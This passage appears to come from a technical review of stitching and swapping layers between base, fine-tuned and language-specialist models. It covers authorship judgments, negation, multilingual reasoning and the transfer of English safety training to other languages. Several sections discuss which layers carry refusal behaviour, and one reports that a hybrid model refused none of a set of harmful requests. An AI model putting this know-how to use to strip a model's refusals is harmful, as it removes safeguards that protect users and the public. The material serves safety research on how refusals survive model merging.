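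Laubrock stitched together versions of two 32-layer models, Apertus 1.5 8B and OLMo 2 7B, whose developers had released a checkpoint from each stage of training. For each model, one parent was the base model and the other was the version after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example dialogues. Both parents came from the same pretrained weights, so the running state could pass from one to the other unchanged. The last column of the table shows each d′ converted back into an AUC.

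| Model | Lower layers | Higher layers | d′ | AI text scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | all base | all base | +0.43 | 62% |
| Apertus | all fine-tuned | all fine-tuned | −0.04 | 49% |
| Apertus | 8 base | 24 fine-tuned | +0.59 | 66% |
| Apertus | 8 fine-tuned | 24 base | −0.50 | 36% |
| OLMo 2 | all base | all base | −0.12 | 47% |
| OLMo 2 | all fine-tuned | all fine-tuned | −0.50 | 36% |
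| OLMo 2 | 16 base | 16 fine-tuned | −0.01 | 50% |
| OLMo 2 | 6 fine-tuned | 26 base | −0.48 | 37% |

Fine-tuning made both Apertus and OLMo 2 worse at judging the texts. The base Apertus model judged them at least as well as before when it was given 24 fine-tuned higher layers, which suggests that those layers don't carry the deficit. Eight fine-tuned lower layers were enough to remove its ability to tell the texts apart. In OLMo 2, six fine-tuned lower layers under 26 base layers reproduced the whole deficit. The effect built up gradually, over layers 3 to 8 in Apertus and layers 1 to 14 in OLMo 2, counting from one.

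In Apertus, the hybrid with eight fine-tuned lower layers scored −0.50, well below the fine-tuned model itself, so those layers did more than pass on its behaviour. The hybrid also gave the two answer words a combined probability of only 0.39, against 0.68 in the base model and 0.83 in the fine-tuned one. With only one fine-tuned layer at the bottom, the base model improved to +0.73, better than either parent. Laubrock checked whether stitching disturbs judgments in general by testing the hybrids on true and false factual statements, where fine-tuning had changed little. The hybrids scored within or close to the parents' range. But the models were good at that task, and Laubrock acknowledges that small disturbances matter more when a model is near chance.

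On a second set of texts, 300 short chat messages, replacing the fine-tuned model's lower layers with the base model's again removed most or all of the effect of fine-tuning. However, copying eight fine-tuned lower layers into the base model was no longer enough to produce the effect. It took 16 layers, the lower half of the model.

### When the cut decides the answer

Laubrock also stitched the models on negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." On these statements, fine-tuning improved the models' judgement from poor to good. The table gives d′ for 300 pairs of true and false statements, where the highest possible value is 4.15.

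| Base layers at the bottom | Fine-tuned layers above | Apertus | OLMo 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 | 4.15 | 3.20 |
| 8 | 24 | 4.15 | 3.76 |
| 16 | 16 | −0.94 | 0.38 |
| 32 | 0 | −0.87 | 0.63 |

Copying the top 24 layers into the base model carried over the whole improvement, while copying the top 16 carried over none of it. Whether the higher layers appear to decide this behaviour therefore depends on which cut is tested. In Apertus, 12 fine-tuned layers at the bottom were also enough. The layers that mattered were somewhere between the 9th and the 16th, and any part of the network that contained enough of them carried the behaviour.

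The conflict between the Qwen and Llama pairs could have a similar explanation. If the layers that matter for refusal lie near the middle, a small difference in their position could put most of them in the lower half of one model and the higher half of another. The best MLP block in Zong and colleagues' searches, layers 8 to 11 counting from zero, falls within the range that mattered for negation. This overlap may be a coincidence, because the behaviours are different and that block was better than the others by only small margins. Repeating Laubrock's sweep on the two refusing donors would test this explanation directly.

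Developers train refusals deliberately, so the negated statements are probably a closer parallel to refusal than the authorship task is. A search of OLMo 2's 939,344 fine-tuning conversations found 2,685 requests to judge whether a statement is true, but none to judge whether an AI had written a text. The damage to authorship judgments therefore looks like a side effect of fine-tuning, whereas fine-tuning may have taught the models to handle negation. Neither experiment measured whether a hybrid declines a harmful request.

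Stitching also doesn't show where the computation happens. Laubrock concludes that the weights of the lower layers are enough to carry the authorship deficit into another network, but they may do so by changing what the higher layers receive. Laubrock cites a 2026 study by Y. Zhou that swapped lower and higher layers between base and post-trained models and found that the effect of changes in late layers can depend on changes in earlier computation. This would explain why copying a higher layer by itself can have little effect, even when training has changed that layer a great deal.

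The Apertus hybrid with eight base layers at the bottom judged authorship better than either parent. Laubrock therefore suggests that developers might repair side effects of fine-tuning in this way, but leaves open whether such a hybrid would keep the intended effects. The repair could remove refusals, for example. In the Llama pair, the hybrid that kept the recipient's lower half under the donor's higher half refused none of the TwinPrompt requests.

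### Swapping blocks between base and fine-tuned models

*A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) measured how much fine-tuning changes each layer. In the 13-billion-weight OLMo 2 model, attention weights changed about twice as much in the final layer as in the early ones. In the 32-billion-weight model, the internal states of the base and fine-tuned versions stayed very similar through most of the network and diverged near the top. These measurements may suggest that the higher layers decide behaviour, but they do not show what happens when those layers are copied into another model.

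The researchers replaced blocks of layers in base models with the corresponding blocks from fine-tuned versions, and vice versa. They tested the hybrids on MMLU, on sets of mathematics, programming, conversation and ordinary text, and on ToxiGen, a collection of machine-generated statements designed to test hate-speech detectors.

On MMLU, replacing the first fifth of the 13B model's layers lowered the score by 0.001, replacing the last fifth lowered it by 0.002, and replacing middle layers raised it by 0.003. If the researchers used samples of 1,000 questions, as in some of their other analyses, these changes amount to one, two and three questions. They interpret the results as an inverted U, with the middle layers the safest to replace, and say the trend is consistent across models and datasets, but differences this small cannot support a firm ranking of layers.

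The researchers attribute the small effects to how little the base and fine-tuned models differ internally. Swapping layers can show where a behaviour is located only if the parent models behave differently. Apart from the control task, Laubrock stitched models only on tasks where fine-tuning had clearly changed the answers, and Zong and colleagues kept only prompts on which the donor and recipient disagreed.

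The ToxiGen swap comes closest to a safety test, but Zhao, Gong and colleagues plot its results without discussing their size. It is also weak evidence about refusal, since a model can do well on a test about hateful statements and still write them on request. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained a small set of added weights in one tenth of the 13B model's layers at a time. Accuracy on ToxiGen was 0.477 when those weights were in the fifth tenth and 0.382 when they were in the last. That experiment shows where new training works best, but not which existing layers a developer would have to copy.

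### Joining models that do not share an ancestor

All the hybrids so far combine close relatives. The running states of separately pretrained models may not match, even in length, so researchers insert a map between the lower layers of one and the higher layers of the other. In its simplest form, the map takes a state h from the first model and gives the second model

h′ = Wh + b

where W is a matrix and b a list of constants, both learned from data.

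Baek, Li and Tegmark (2024), in *Generalization from Starvation*, trained such maps to reduce the stitched model's error in predicting the next piece of text. They joined models of different sizes within the OPT and Pythia families. They also joined Mistral-7B-Instruct to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which come from different companies and split text into fragments differently. The stitched models worked at a range of cut positions, though their prediction errors were somewhat higher than those of the originals. Middle-layer states were fairly easy to connect to other parts of a network, later layers were progressively harder, and the initial text embeddings were extremely hard.

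Baek and colleagues judged the hybrids by prediction error and samples of text. One sample, from two stitched Pythia models, reads smoothly but describes functional MRI as a way to generate images of the heart, when it is mainly used to study brain activity. A low prediction error shows that much of the information got through, but a particular behaviour could still be missing. They did not report on refusals, even though the Mistral and Llama models had both been trained to follow instructions.

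A refusal test on such a hybrid would be harder to interpret than one on related models. Harmful requests are a tiny part of ordinary text, so a map trained to predict that text could lose the signal that triggers refusal with almost no increase in its prediction error. If the hybrid then complied, the cause might be the map rather than the choice of layers. Training the map on examples of refusal would create the opposite problem, because the map itself could learn to produce refusals. For running states of 4,096 numbers, W alone has about 17 million weights, and Cross-Model Neuron Transfer changed a model's refusals by copying fewer than 2 million. A fair test would train the map on text without refusals, then check whether the hybrid refuses only when the donor does.

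### Layers as reusable parts

Al-Zuraiqi (2026), in *Neural Organ Transplantation (NOT)*, proposes training a few layers on specialist text, saving them as a file and inserting them into other models. In experiments on GPT-2, TinyLlama and GPT-OSS-20B, Al-Zuraiqi removed all but three consecutive layers near the middle of each model and trained those three between the model's own text embeddings and output matrix. Al-Zuraiqi then inserted the trained layers at various depths in a model of the same architecture and trained that model further. The recommended version of this second round of training adjusted the inserted layers and the layer on either side.

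The main measure was perplexity, which is the exponential of the average prediction error. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely continuations, and 1 means perfect prediction. The inserted layers worked best near the bottom of the network:

| Model | Inserted near the bottom | Inserted near the top |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3.50 (position 1) | 9.58 (position 10) |
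| TinyLlama | 1.00 (position 3) | 1.63 (position 18) |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1.00 (position 4) | 3.88 (position 20) |

The same three layers went into every position, so the comparison shows where a model best tolerates an insertion. It does not add support for the view that lower layers decide behaviour. The result also cannot be credited to the copied weights alone, because there was further training after the insertion.

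These numbers may be unreliable. A perplexity of 1.00 on unseen encyclopedia text would mean the model predicted every word almost perfectly, which suggests an error in the test or an overlap with the training data. Elsewhere in the paper, unmodified GPT-2 has a perplexity of 698, and training all of its weights on text from the same collection worsens this to 1,352. The test set had 100 samples, and the experiments used one fixed random seed.

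Al-Zuraiqi also tried learned maps on both sides of the inserted layers. In GPT-2, with 1,000 training samples, this gave a perplexity of 38.68, compared with 27.99 when the layers were inserted directly. Direct insertion also trained more of the model, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the maps. Each set of layers went back into the architecture it came from, so the experiments provide little evidence about joining unrelated models.

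None of the listed measures (perplexity, its variation across positions, training time and performance on text from another domain) would detect a change in refusals. GPT-OSS-20B would have been a natural model to test for such a change, because OpenAI trained it to refuse harmful requests and the procedure replaces three of its 24 layers with layers retrained on encyclopedia text.

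## Swapping layers between languages

Laubrock's stitching experiments cut a network once, into a lower and a higher part. Researchers who adapt models to new languages often cut it twice, because they think the lowest and highest layers handle the particular language, while the middle layers do much the same work in any language. On this view, the lower layers convert a Swahili question into an internal form that the middle layers can use, and the higher layers turn the result back into Swahili. A developer could then combine the middle layers of a model that learned a skill in English with the lower and higher layers of a model that works well in Swahili.

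Some of the evidence comes from mixture-of-experts models, which have many small MLPs in each layer and a router that picks a few of them for each fragment of text. (These "experts" are parts of one model, not separately fine-tuned models.) *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) compares which small MLPs several models use for Hebrew and for English. In every model, the choices differed most in the deepest layers. In the two Qwen models, they also differed in the earliest layers, so the idea that both the first and last layers are language-specific fits some models better than others. *RA-MoE* (2026) reports that, in the middle layers, the small MLPs used for the same task in different languages overlapped about 8.4 times as much as those used for different tasks.

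Those studies only observe which parts are active. In *One Model to Translate Them All?* (2026), the researchers merged translation models for several languages, then replaced the merged model's final layers with those from the model fine-tuned for the target language. Translation from English into Indian languages improved, and the improvement grew as they replaced more layers.

### Earlier methods that froze the body of a model

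The idea of a shared middle is older than current chat models. Artetxe, Ruder and Yogatama tested an extreme version of it in *On the Cross-lingual Transferability of Monolingual Representations* (2019), using BERT, an early transformer trained to fill in missing words. They first trained a model on English alone. They then froze all its layers and learned new embeddings, the table that converts fragments of text into numbers, from text in a second language. Next they fine-tuned the layers on an English task, keeping the English embeddings frozen. Finally, they swapped in the second language's embeddings and tested the model on the same task in that language.

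XNLI tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The basic method averaged 67.8% across 15 languages, where guessing would give about 33%. Models trained on English and the second language together from the start averaged 71.1%. Learning the second language's word positions separately, and adding noise during fine-tuning, raised the frozen model's average to 70.0%. Layers trained only on English text could therefore work nearly as well in other languages as layers trained on both languages, once the embeddings put those languages into a form the layers could use.

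*Mini-Model Adaptation* (2022) describes a faster version of this method, which learns the new embeddings on a shallow model aligned with the full one. Adaptation was 1.6 or 2.3 times as fast on average, depending on how the researchers built the shallow model. *Embedding structure matters* (2023) reports that the frozen-body method worked poorly on XLM-R, which was already multilingual. When the new embeddings started from random values, the adapted model did much worse than the unmodified one in every experiment. The researchers think this is partly because XLM-R represents different languages, or at least different scripts, in separate regions, and the new embeddings did not line up with them. The same kind of mismatch can make a layer transplant fail.

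Related work on multilingual models uses "realignment" to mean training a model to give matching words in translated sentences similar internal states, which has nothing to do with safety. In *AlignFreeze*, Bakos, Gaschi and colleagues (2025) compared realigning a whole model with realigning it while its lower or upper half was frozen. They then unfroze everything and fine-tuned the model on an English task. They tested three models in 34 languages, or 102 combinations, on labelling words as nouns, verbs and so on. After full realignment, accuracy rose by more than one standard deviation in 74 combinations and fell by that much in 2. The corresponding counts were 84 and 0 with the lower half frozen, and 64 and 8 with the upper half frozen.

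Bakos and colleagues conclude that realignment affects all layers but damages the lower ones most, especially on basic linguistic tasks. Freezing the lower half did not help with question answering, where 23 of 33 combinations got worse, the same number as with full realignment. Their models label or locate text instead of writing answers, so they have no refusals to preserve.

### Building one model from two experts

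Bandarkar and colleagues applied the same idea to two models instead of one. They trained their mathematics experts on English word problems and their language experts on translation, question answering and other non-mathematical tasks. They trained each expert on 30,000 to 40,000 examples and kept three of each kind, which gave nine possible pairs per language.

They then examined which weights the training had changed. In the language experts, the attention weights changed most, particularly in the first and last couple of layers, while the MLP weights hardly changed except in the last few layers. In the mathematics experts, the lower half of the network stayed nearly the same, while both attention and MLP weights changed in the upper half. As a more direct test, they reset the bottom five and top two layers of the mathematics experts to their original values, and the experts kept their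 improvement in mathematics. Those seven layers could therefore be replaced with layers from the language expert.

For a model with L layers, the method needs four numbers: b and u, the layers to take from the language expert at the bottom and top, and s and t, the layers to average at the lower and upper joins. From the bottom up, the hybrid has:

1. b layers from the language expert
2. s averaged layers
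3. L − b − s − t − u layers from the mathematics expert
4. t averaged layers
5. u layers from the language expert.

With 32 layers, b = 5 and the other three numbers set to 1, the language expert supplies layers 0 to 4 and layer 31, layers 5 and 30 are averages, and the mathematics expert supplies the 24 layers from 6 to 29. If m and l are the two experts' values for a weight, its value in an averaged layer is

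(αm + βl) / (α + β)

where α and β set how much each expert counts. The embeddings and the output matrix also worked best as averages of the two experts.

The averaged layers are optional, since they brought no significant gain. (The published pseudocode has an "or" where the method needs an "and". Followed literally, it would never average a layer, but this is probably a misprint.)

The main test was MGSM, a set of 250 school mathematics problems translated into several languages. The table gives the percentage solved, averaged over the three experts of each kind or over the nine pairs. The last two columns use the best settings found for each method.

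| Language | Original model | Language expert | Mathematics expert | Plain average of both | Layer swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 24.8 | 24.7 | 29.5 | 29.3 | 32.8 |
| Telugu | 12.0 | 20.0 | 20.1 | 20.9 | 23.0 |
| Bengali | 29.2 | 33.5 | 38.3 | 36.8 | 38.7 |
| Japanese | 33.6 | 35.9 | 42.7 | 38.7 | 40.1 |

Layer swapping beat plain averaging in all four languages, but its advantage over the mathematics expert was much less consistent. Bandarkar and colleagues report a 10% gain over the individual experts and other merging methods across the four languages. The averages in the table imply relative changes from the mathematics expert of +11% in Swahili, +14% in Telugu, +1% in Bengali and −6% in Japanese. With the default settings, the Bengali hybrids also fell below the mathematics expert, at 37.1. The researchers note that their Japanese experts were perhaps the weakest, and suggest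 that swapping helps most in languages with little training data, though four languages are too few to confirm this.

For Swahili, they also trained models on both datasets together. These averaged 32.1, almost the same as the hybrids. The best hybrid reached 37.2 and the best jointly trained model 32.8, which the researchers take as a sign that swapping can achieve higher scores. However, they picked the best hybrid from nine and the best jointly trained model from three, so chance would favour the hybrids even if the methods were equally good.

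### Why train layers and then discard them?

In layer swapping, both experts train all their layers, and the hybrid then discards part of each. Training only the layers the hybrid will use seems more sensible, since they would not depend on changes that are later discarded. Bandarkar and Peng (2025), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Model Merging for Cross-Lingual Transfer in LLMs*, tested this on four instruction-tuned models of 7 or 8 billion weights in Bengali, Swahili and Telugu. They compared layer swapping with mixed training, in which one model trains all its weights on both datasets. They also tried an alternating method, which updates the language layers on a batch of language data, then the remaining layers on a batch of mathematics, and so on. The table gives the average percentage of MGSM problems solved in the three languages.

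| Training | Problems solved (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 19.0 |
| Mathematics data only | 19.6 |
| Language data only | 20.3 |
| Mixed data, all weights | 20.4 |
| Alternating data, separate layers | 21.0 |
| Layer swap, experts trained only in the layers used | 20.4 |
| Layer swap, experts trained in full | 21.5 |

Hybrids made from fully trained experts scored 1.1 points higher than those made from partly trained ones. With LoRA, the scores were 20.8 and 20.0 respectively. Bandarkar and Peng had expected the alternating method to do best because it coordinates the two sets of layers during training, but it came second.

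One of their two explanations is that training works better when it can adjust many weights at once, even if most of the changes turn out to be unnecessary. They compare this to research on pruning, where training a full network and then removing weights gives a better model than removing the same weights first. They tested this by training the four models on English mathematics. When they froze the bottom six and top two layers, the models solved 79.7% of the English problems. When they trained every layer and then reset those eight, the models solved 80.0%. They also tried two other ways of dividing the weights. With one, both methods gave 79.8%. With the other, freezing gave 79.4% and resetting gave 79.8%. Freezing the middle layers, and so training the wrong part of the network, gave 78.2%, slightly below the models' 78.4% before this training.

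Resetting never did worse than freezing, which fits the explanation, but the support is weak because a difference of 0.3 points is about three answers in a thousand. The 1.1-point difference between the hybrids is better evidence that full training helps, although it doesn't show why.

The other explanation is for why layers from different experts work together with so little trouble. Citing earlier research, Bandarkar and Peng argue that when fine-tuning changes a heavily trained model only slightly, the weight differences within a layer behave almost linearly, so each change has roughly the same effect whether or not the others are present. In Zong and colleagues' transplants, by contrast, the effect of each block depended on the blocks already copied. Linearity may hold for light mathematics training but fail for training that changes a model's behaviour a great deal.

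Bandarkar and Peng found statistically significant differences among the methods overall, but acknowledge that the gains are small. They also tried three ways of dividing the layers and generally reported the best one. Mixed training involves no such choice, so this selection may explain part of why it did worse.

### Keeping the language of reasoning

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, usually in English whatever the language of the question. In *Rethinking the Multilingual Reasoning Gap with Layer Swap*, Lasbordes, Chatelain and Seddah (2026) wanted models that reason in the user's language without losing accuracy. They trained six specialist models from the 36-layer Qwen3-8B-Base, one each for English, French, German, Spanish, Chinese and Swahili. Each trained on about 10 billion tokens. The English examples came from an existing dataset, which they machine-translated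 into the other five languages.

For each of those five languages, they also trained a comparison model that read questions and answered in that language but reasoned in English. The specialists scored 1.9 to 3.5 points lower than these models, averaged over five benchmarks of mathematics, science, general knowledge and programming.

To decide which layers to swap, Lasbordes and colleagues measured how far the six specialists' weight differences agreed at each depth. With A and B for the weight differences of two specialists at one layer, their cosine is

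cos(A, B) = (A · B) / (‖A‖ ‖B‖)

The similarity between two weight changes is 1 if training changed the weights in the same direction and about 0 if the changes are unrelated. The average over the 15 pairs was low at both ends of the network, rose sharply between layers 9 and 13, and was about 0.6 from layer 13 to layer 22, counting from zero. The changes were similar in size across all layers, so the higher similarity in the middle layers was not simply due to their weights having changed very little.

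A second measure, the share of the six changes that lies along a single direction, was 65% to 74% in the same layers. It adds little independent evidence because it depends on the cosines. If all six changes have the same size and every pair has a cosine of 0.6, the share must be (1 + 5 × 0.6) / 6, or about 67%. The six specialists were also trained on translations of the same examples, so the results show that the same content changes the middle layers in similar ways in different languages. Other content might produce a different pattern.

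The researchers next made seven French hybrids, each with a different set of ten consecutive layers from the English specialist. They measured accuracy on French benchmarks and the share of reasoning that a language classifier recognised as French. Accuracy improved clearly only when the hybrid received the English specialist's middle layers. The reasoning stayed almost entirely in French when the copied layers ended at layer 22 or below, but hybrids with higher English layers did not reliably reason in French. Layers 13 to 22 gave the best combination of accuracy and French reasoning, so the researchers copied the same range for German, Spanish and Swahili. In Chinese, this range made about 60% of the reasoning texts switch to English partway through, a problem the researchers solved by copying only layers 13 to 20.

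| Language | Specialist | After the swap | Comparison model reasoning in English | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 72.36 | 74.74 | 75.04 | 89% |
| German | 72.59 | 75.15 | 75.67 | 83% |
| Spanish | 72.41 | 74.80 | 74.32 | all |
| Chinese | 70.80 | 71.62 | 73.89 | 27% |
| Swahili | 66.98 | 69.09 | 70.52 | 60% |

The German, Spanish and Swahili results are the most convincing because the researchers chose the layers using French. A smaller French model, SmolLM3-3B, showed a similar pattern. Its score rose from 53.6 to 55.0, compared with 55.5 for reasoning in English.

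The source of the copied layers mattered. The French model scored 72.12 with layers 13 to 22 from the German specialist and 72.34 with the same layers from the Chinese specialist, no better than before the swap. Lasbordes and colleagues suggest that the base model's internal states are already closest to English, which lets English training build stronger reasoning in the middle layers. But the English specialist was also the only one trained on text that hadn't been machine-translated, and this cleaner data could also explain its advantage.

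Bandarkar and colleagues conjectured that longer training would make averaged layers necessary at the joins. Lasbordes and colleagues' hybrids worked with layers joined directly, even though the 2026 specialists had trained on far more data, with a learning rate (the size of each adjustment) at least 250 times as high. Shared training examples may have kept the specialists compatible, so two models trained for very different purposes might still need averaged layers between them.

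### Ability scores and refusals

Layer swapping can combine abilities from separate training runs without further training, at least between closely related models. However, none of these studies measured refusals, and their scores cannot be used to infer them, because MGSM problems give a model no reason to refuse. Two hybrids could solve exactly the same problems even if one declined every request for help with a crime and the other declined none. Refusals would lower the score only if a model over-refused so severely that it declined ordinary arithmetic.

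The French and Chinese layer tests illustrate the difference. The language in which a model reasons is a disposition, since a model that switches to English may still be able to reason in Chinese. Two extra layers from the English specialist were enough to change the language in over half of the Chinese reasoning texts. Lasbordes and colleagues noticed this because they ran a language classifier alongside the accuracy tests, but their evaluation would not have detected a change in how often the model refused.

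The starting models also matter. Bandarkar and colleagues started with a pretrained model, which probably had few refusals to lose. Bandarkar and Peng started with instruction-tuned models, including Llama 3.1 Instruct, so both the fine-tuning and the swap could have weakened existing refusals without affecting the mathematics scores.

The 2026 specialists would be better subjects for a refusal test. About 4% of the English examples concerned safety, but they were short and made up only about 0.3% of the text. The other specialists were trained on translations of the same collection, so each may have learned to refuse in its own language. A swap would then join middle layers trained on English refusals to outer layers trained on refusals in another language, such as Swahili. Lasbordes and colleagues warn that their specialists had no additional safety training and may behave unsafely. They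 released the models, so other researchers could compare refusals before and after the swap, much as *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety* (2026) does with experts trained specifically for safety.

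## Whether English safety training reaches other languages

Most safety training data is in English, and chat models tend to give more harmful answers in languages with less training data. In *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety*, Shin and Hwang tried to narrow this gap by combining layers from an English safety expert with layers from experts in Korean, Bengali, Swahili and Telugu. Bandarkar and colleagues used the same idea to transfer mathematics skills learned in English.

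Shin and Hwang started with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen3 8B, which both already had safety training. On MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful prompts in several languages, these models gave unsafe answers to 10.2% and 21.9% of the English prompts, respectively. The experiment therefore tests whether further safety training carries over, but can't show whether copied layers would produce refusals in a model that had none. For each starting model, Shin and Hwang trained the safety expert on 2,000 English safety examples and each language expert on 70,000 to 80,000 general instructions.

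### Choosing layers by how much they changed

Bandarkar and colleagues chose by hand which layers to take from each expert. Shin and Hwang use a rule based on how far training moved each layer's weights. With θ for a layer's weights, they first calculate the relative change

n = ‖θ(expert) − θ(start)‖ / ‖θ(start)‖

They divide n by the sum of n over all layers, which gives the layer's share p of that expert's total change. The layer's score is then

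d = p(safety) − p(language)

The hybrid receives the safety expert's layer if d is above 0.001, the language expert's layer if d is below −0.001, and an equal average of the two otherwise. A second version applies the same rule to attention and MLP sublayers separately. The table works through one layer using this version, with invented numbers.

| Invented layer | Attention | MLP |
|---|---|---|
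| Size of starting weights | 50 | 100 |
| Size of safety expert's change | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Relative change | 0.0020 | 0.0015 |
| Share of safety expert's total (0.100) | 0.0200 | 0.0150 |
| Size of language expert's change | 0.020 | 0.036 |
| Relative change | 0.00040 | 0.00036 |
| Share of language expert's total (0.025) | 0.0160 | 0.0144 |
| Score d | 0.0040 | 0.0006 |
| Hybrid receives | safety expert's weights | average of both |

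Here both sublayers changed at least four times as much in the safety expert as in the language expert. Dividing each expert's change by its total makes the comparison about where the changes are concentrated. Otherwise the safety expert would score higher on almost every sublayer simply because its training was more intense.

The rule measures only how far weights moved, not what effect the movement had. A layer could change a lot because the safety examples were written in a particular style. Cross-Model Neuron Transfer instead scores weights by their estimated effect on the model's answers.

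On Llama, the safety expert's changes were relatively large in the middle layers, while the language experts' were relatively large in the bottom and top layers. This fits the common view that the outer layers are language-specific, but the pattern was less clear in Bengali and Swahili.

### Unsafe rates in four languages

Two language models judged the answers. Gemma 3 27B was given instructions written for a safety classifier, and Qwen3Guard is itself a safety classifier. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of answers judged unsafe by Gemma, then by Qwen3Guard. For the fixed swap, Shin and Hwang took the bottom eight and top four layers from the language expert in Llama, and the bottom four and top eight in Qwen.

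| Model and language | Starting model | Language expert | Safety expert | Fixed swap | Layer-wise rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Korean | 37.8 / 36.1 | 57.9 / 54.8 | 11.8 / 12.4 | 23.6 / 21.7 | 12.8 / 11.8 |
| Llama, Bengali | 42.8 / 36.6 | 50.0 / 36.9 | 20.0 / 16.6 | 27.3 / 23.2 | 31.2 / 24.8 |
| Llama, Swahili | 55.9 / 14.7 | 58.5 / 17.8 | 33.4 / 10.3 | 40.8 / 14.9 | 48.8 / 13.6 |
| Llama, Telugu | 47.4 / 42.8 | 49.3 / 41.8 | 31.5 / 24.9 | 34.2 / 25.2 | 32.6 / 24.5 |
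| **Llama, average** | 46.0 / 32.6 | 53.9 / 37.8 | 24.2 / 16.0 | 31.5 / 21.2 | 31.4 / 18.7 |
| Qwen, Korean | 10.7 / 11.0 | 44.6 / 40.1 | 6.6 / 6.4 | 7.1 / 7.0 | 6.4 / 6.8 |
| Qwen, Bengali | 32.0 / 17.0 | 36.8 / 20.1 | 31.5 / 14.4 | 31.0 / 15.4 | 26.3 / 15.7 |
| Qwen, Swahili | 72.9 / 27.2 | 73.4 / 27.9 | 75.8 / 31.4 | 74.8 / 29.5 | 74.3 / 29.9 |
| Qwen, Telugu | 50.0 / 33.5 | 52.8 / 41.2 | 51.2 / 34.3 | 47.1 / 34.5 | 45.5 / 33.7 |
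| **Qwen, average** | 41.4 / 22.2 | 51.9 / 32.3 | 41.3 / 21.6 | 40.0 / 21.5 | 38.1 / 21.5 |

Ordinary language training made the models less safe, above all in Korean, and swapping in layers from the safety expert reversed this. The Korean Llama expert's unsafe rate fell from 57.9% to 12.8% under the Gemma judge, and by nearly the same amount under Qwen3Guard. The Korean Qwen expert's rate fell from 44.6% to 6.4%. But in Swahili, the Qwen model with swapped layers stayed near 74% under the Gemma judge, slightly worse than the language expert it came from.

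A lower unsafe rate did not necessarily mean that the hybrids refused more often. Shin and Hwang print one improved answer per language. When asked in Korean how to hide a corpse, the hybrid replied that it could not give legal advice and recommended a professional. When asked in Swahili how to ruin a colleague's reputation, it said, literally, that it could provide information about ways to harm a person, then offered advice on working respectfully. Neither answer gives the help requested, but the first refuses for an odd reason and the second garbles its refusal.

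The two judges also disagree badly on Swahili, rating the same answers from the starting Qwen model 72.9% and 27.2% unsafe. To check the judges, Shin and Hwang had people label answers to 50 prompts in each language, working from Korean translations. Qwen3Guard agreed with the human labels on all 50 Korean answers, 86% of the answers in both Bengali and Telugu, and 70% in Swahili. Gemma agreed on 88% in Korean, 80% in Bengali, 76% in Telugu and 64% in Swahili. The Swahili figures are therefore weak evidence about small differences between methods, though neither judge's ratings show a clear improvement in the Qwen hybrid.

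### How much the selection rule adds

The layer-wise rule and the fixed swap averaged 31.4% and 31.5% on Llama under the Gemma judge. The rule did much better in Korean and slightly better in Telugu, but worse in Bengali and Swahili. Shin and Hwang report that the rule beat the fixed swap in 14 of 20 comparisons, but those 20 include the four averages and count both judges' ratings of the same answers. Without the averages, the rule won 11 of 16, from only eight pairs of model and language. The sublayer version averaged 31.4% and 19.3% on Llama, so finer selection did not help there.

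A different fixed division of the layers could also have done better than the rule. Shin and Hwang tried nine divisions for the Bengali Llama model, and the table gives the unsafe rate for each, as judged by Qwen3Guard.

| Bottom layers from language expert | 2 top layers | 4 top layers | 6 top layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 19.4 | 17.8 | 20.6 |
| 8 | 22.9 | 23.2 | 21.6 |
| 10 | 28.9 | 25.7 | 30.2 |

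The hybrid that took its bottom six and top four layers from the language expert had an unsafe rate of 17.8%, compared with 24.8% for the layer-wise rule. It averaged 44.1 on three tests of general ability, compared with 45.7 for the rule and 44.5 for the fixed swap that Shin and Hwang used as their baseline.

Each additional pair of bottom layers from the language expert raised the unsafe rate, while the number of top layers made no consistent difference. Going from eight to ten bottom layers replaced the safety expert's layers 8 and 9, counting from zero, and raised the rate by about six points on average. Those two layers are within layers 8 to 11, the block that did best in Zong and colleagues' searches. This agreement is suggestive because the experiments used different donors, languages and measures. But the six-point rise was measured in one language with one judge, and going from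 six to eight bottom layers also raised the rate, by about three points.

### The safety expert without a swap

On Llama, the safest model in most of these comparisons was the English safety expert itself. Its average unsafe rate, as judged by Gemma, was 24.2%, compared with 46.0% for the starting model. English safety training had therefore carried over to the other four languages without any layer copying. The hybrids, which include layers from the language experts, kept only part of that effect.

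The layer-wise Llama hybrid gained modestly in exchange, scoring 1.4 to 2.0 points higher than the safety expert on the three tests of general ability. The language experts scored below the starting model on two of those tests, MMMLU (35.3 against 37.3) and MGSM (48.8 against 51.5), so a developer might reasonably have skipped the language training. Swapping layers makes more sense when the language expert has learned something the safety expert lacks.

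On Qwen, the safety expert's unsafe rate in English fell from 21.9% to 1.9%, but its average in the other four languages barely changed. According to Gemma, the safety expert answered 75.8% of the Swahili prompts unsafely, so copying its layers could hardly have made another model's Swahili answers safe. The Swahili result therefore reflects a failure in the donor, where the English training had not carried over to Swahili even before any layers were copied.

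Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Transfers Safety?*, found the same difference between these two models using different training data and a different method. They updated fewer than 1% of the weights, training only on English refusals, and measured the share of harmful prompts the model then complied with. GPT-4o judged the answers, and the averages for AdvBench-x and MultiJail cover several languages.

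| Study and measure (%) | Llama before | Llama after English training | Qwen before | Qwen after English training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shin and Hwang, Gemma | 46.0 | 24.2 | 41.4 | 41.3 |
| Shin and Hwang, Qwen3Guard | 32.6 | 16.0 | 22.2 | 21.6 |
| Zhang and colleagues, MultiJail | 31.5 | 11.0 | 19.9 | 21.7 |
| Zhang and colleagues, AdvBench-x | 30.2 | 7.2 | 15.6 | 12.2 |

English safety training cut the rate on Llama by nearly half or more in every row, but had much less effect on Qwen. The two models differ in too many ways to say why. On a third model, Gemma 2 9B, English-only training had the opposite effect, raising the AdvBench-x figure from 7.8% to 42.9%. Whether English safety training reaches other languages therefore depends heavily on the model. Anyone planning a transplant can check this beforehand by testing the donor in the target language.

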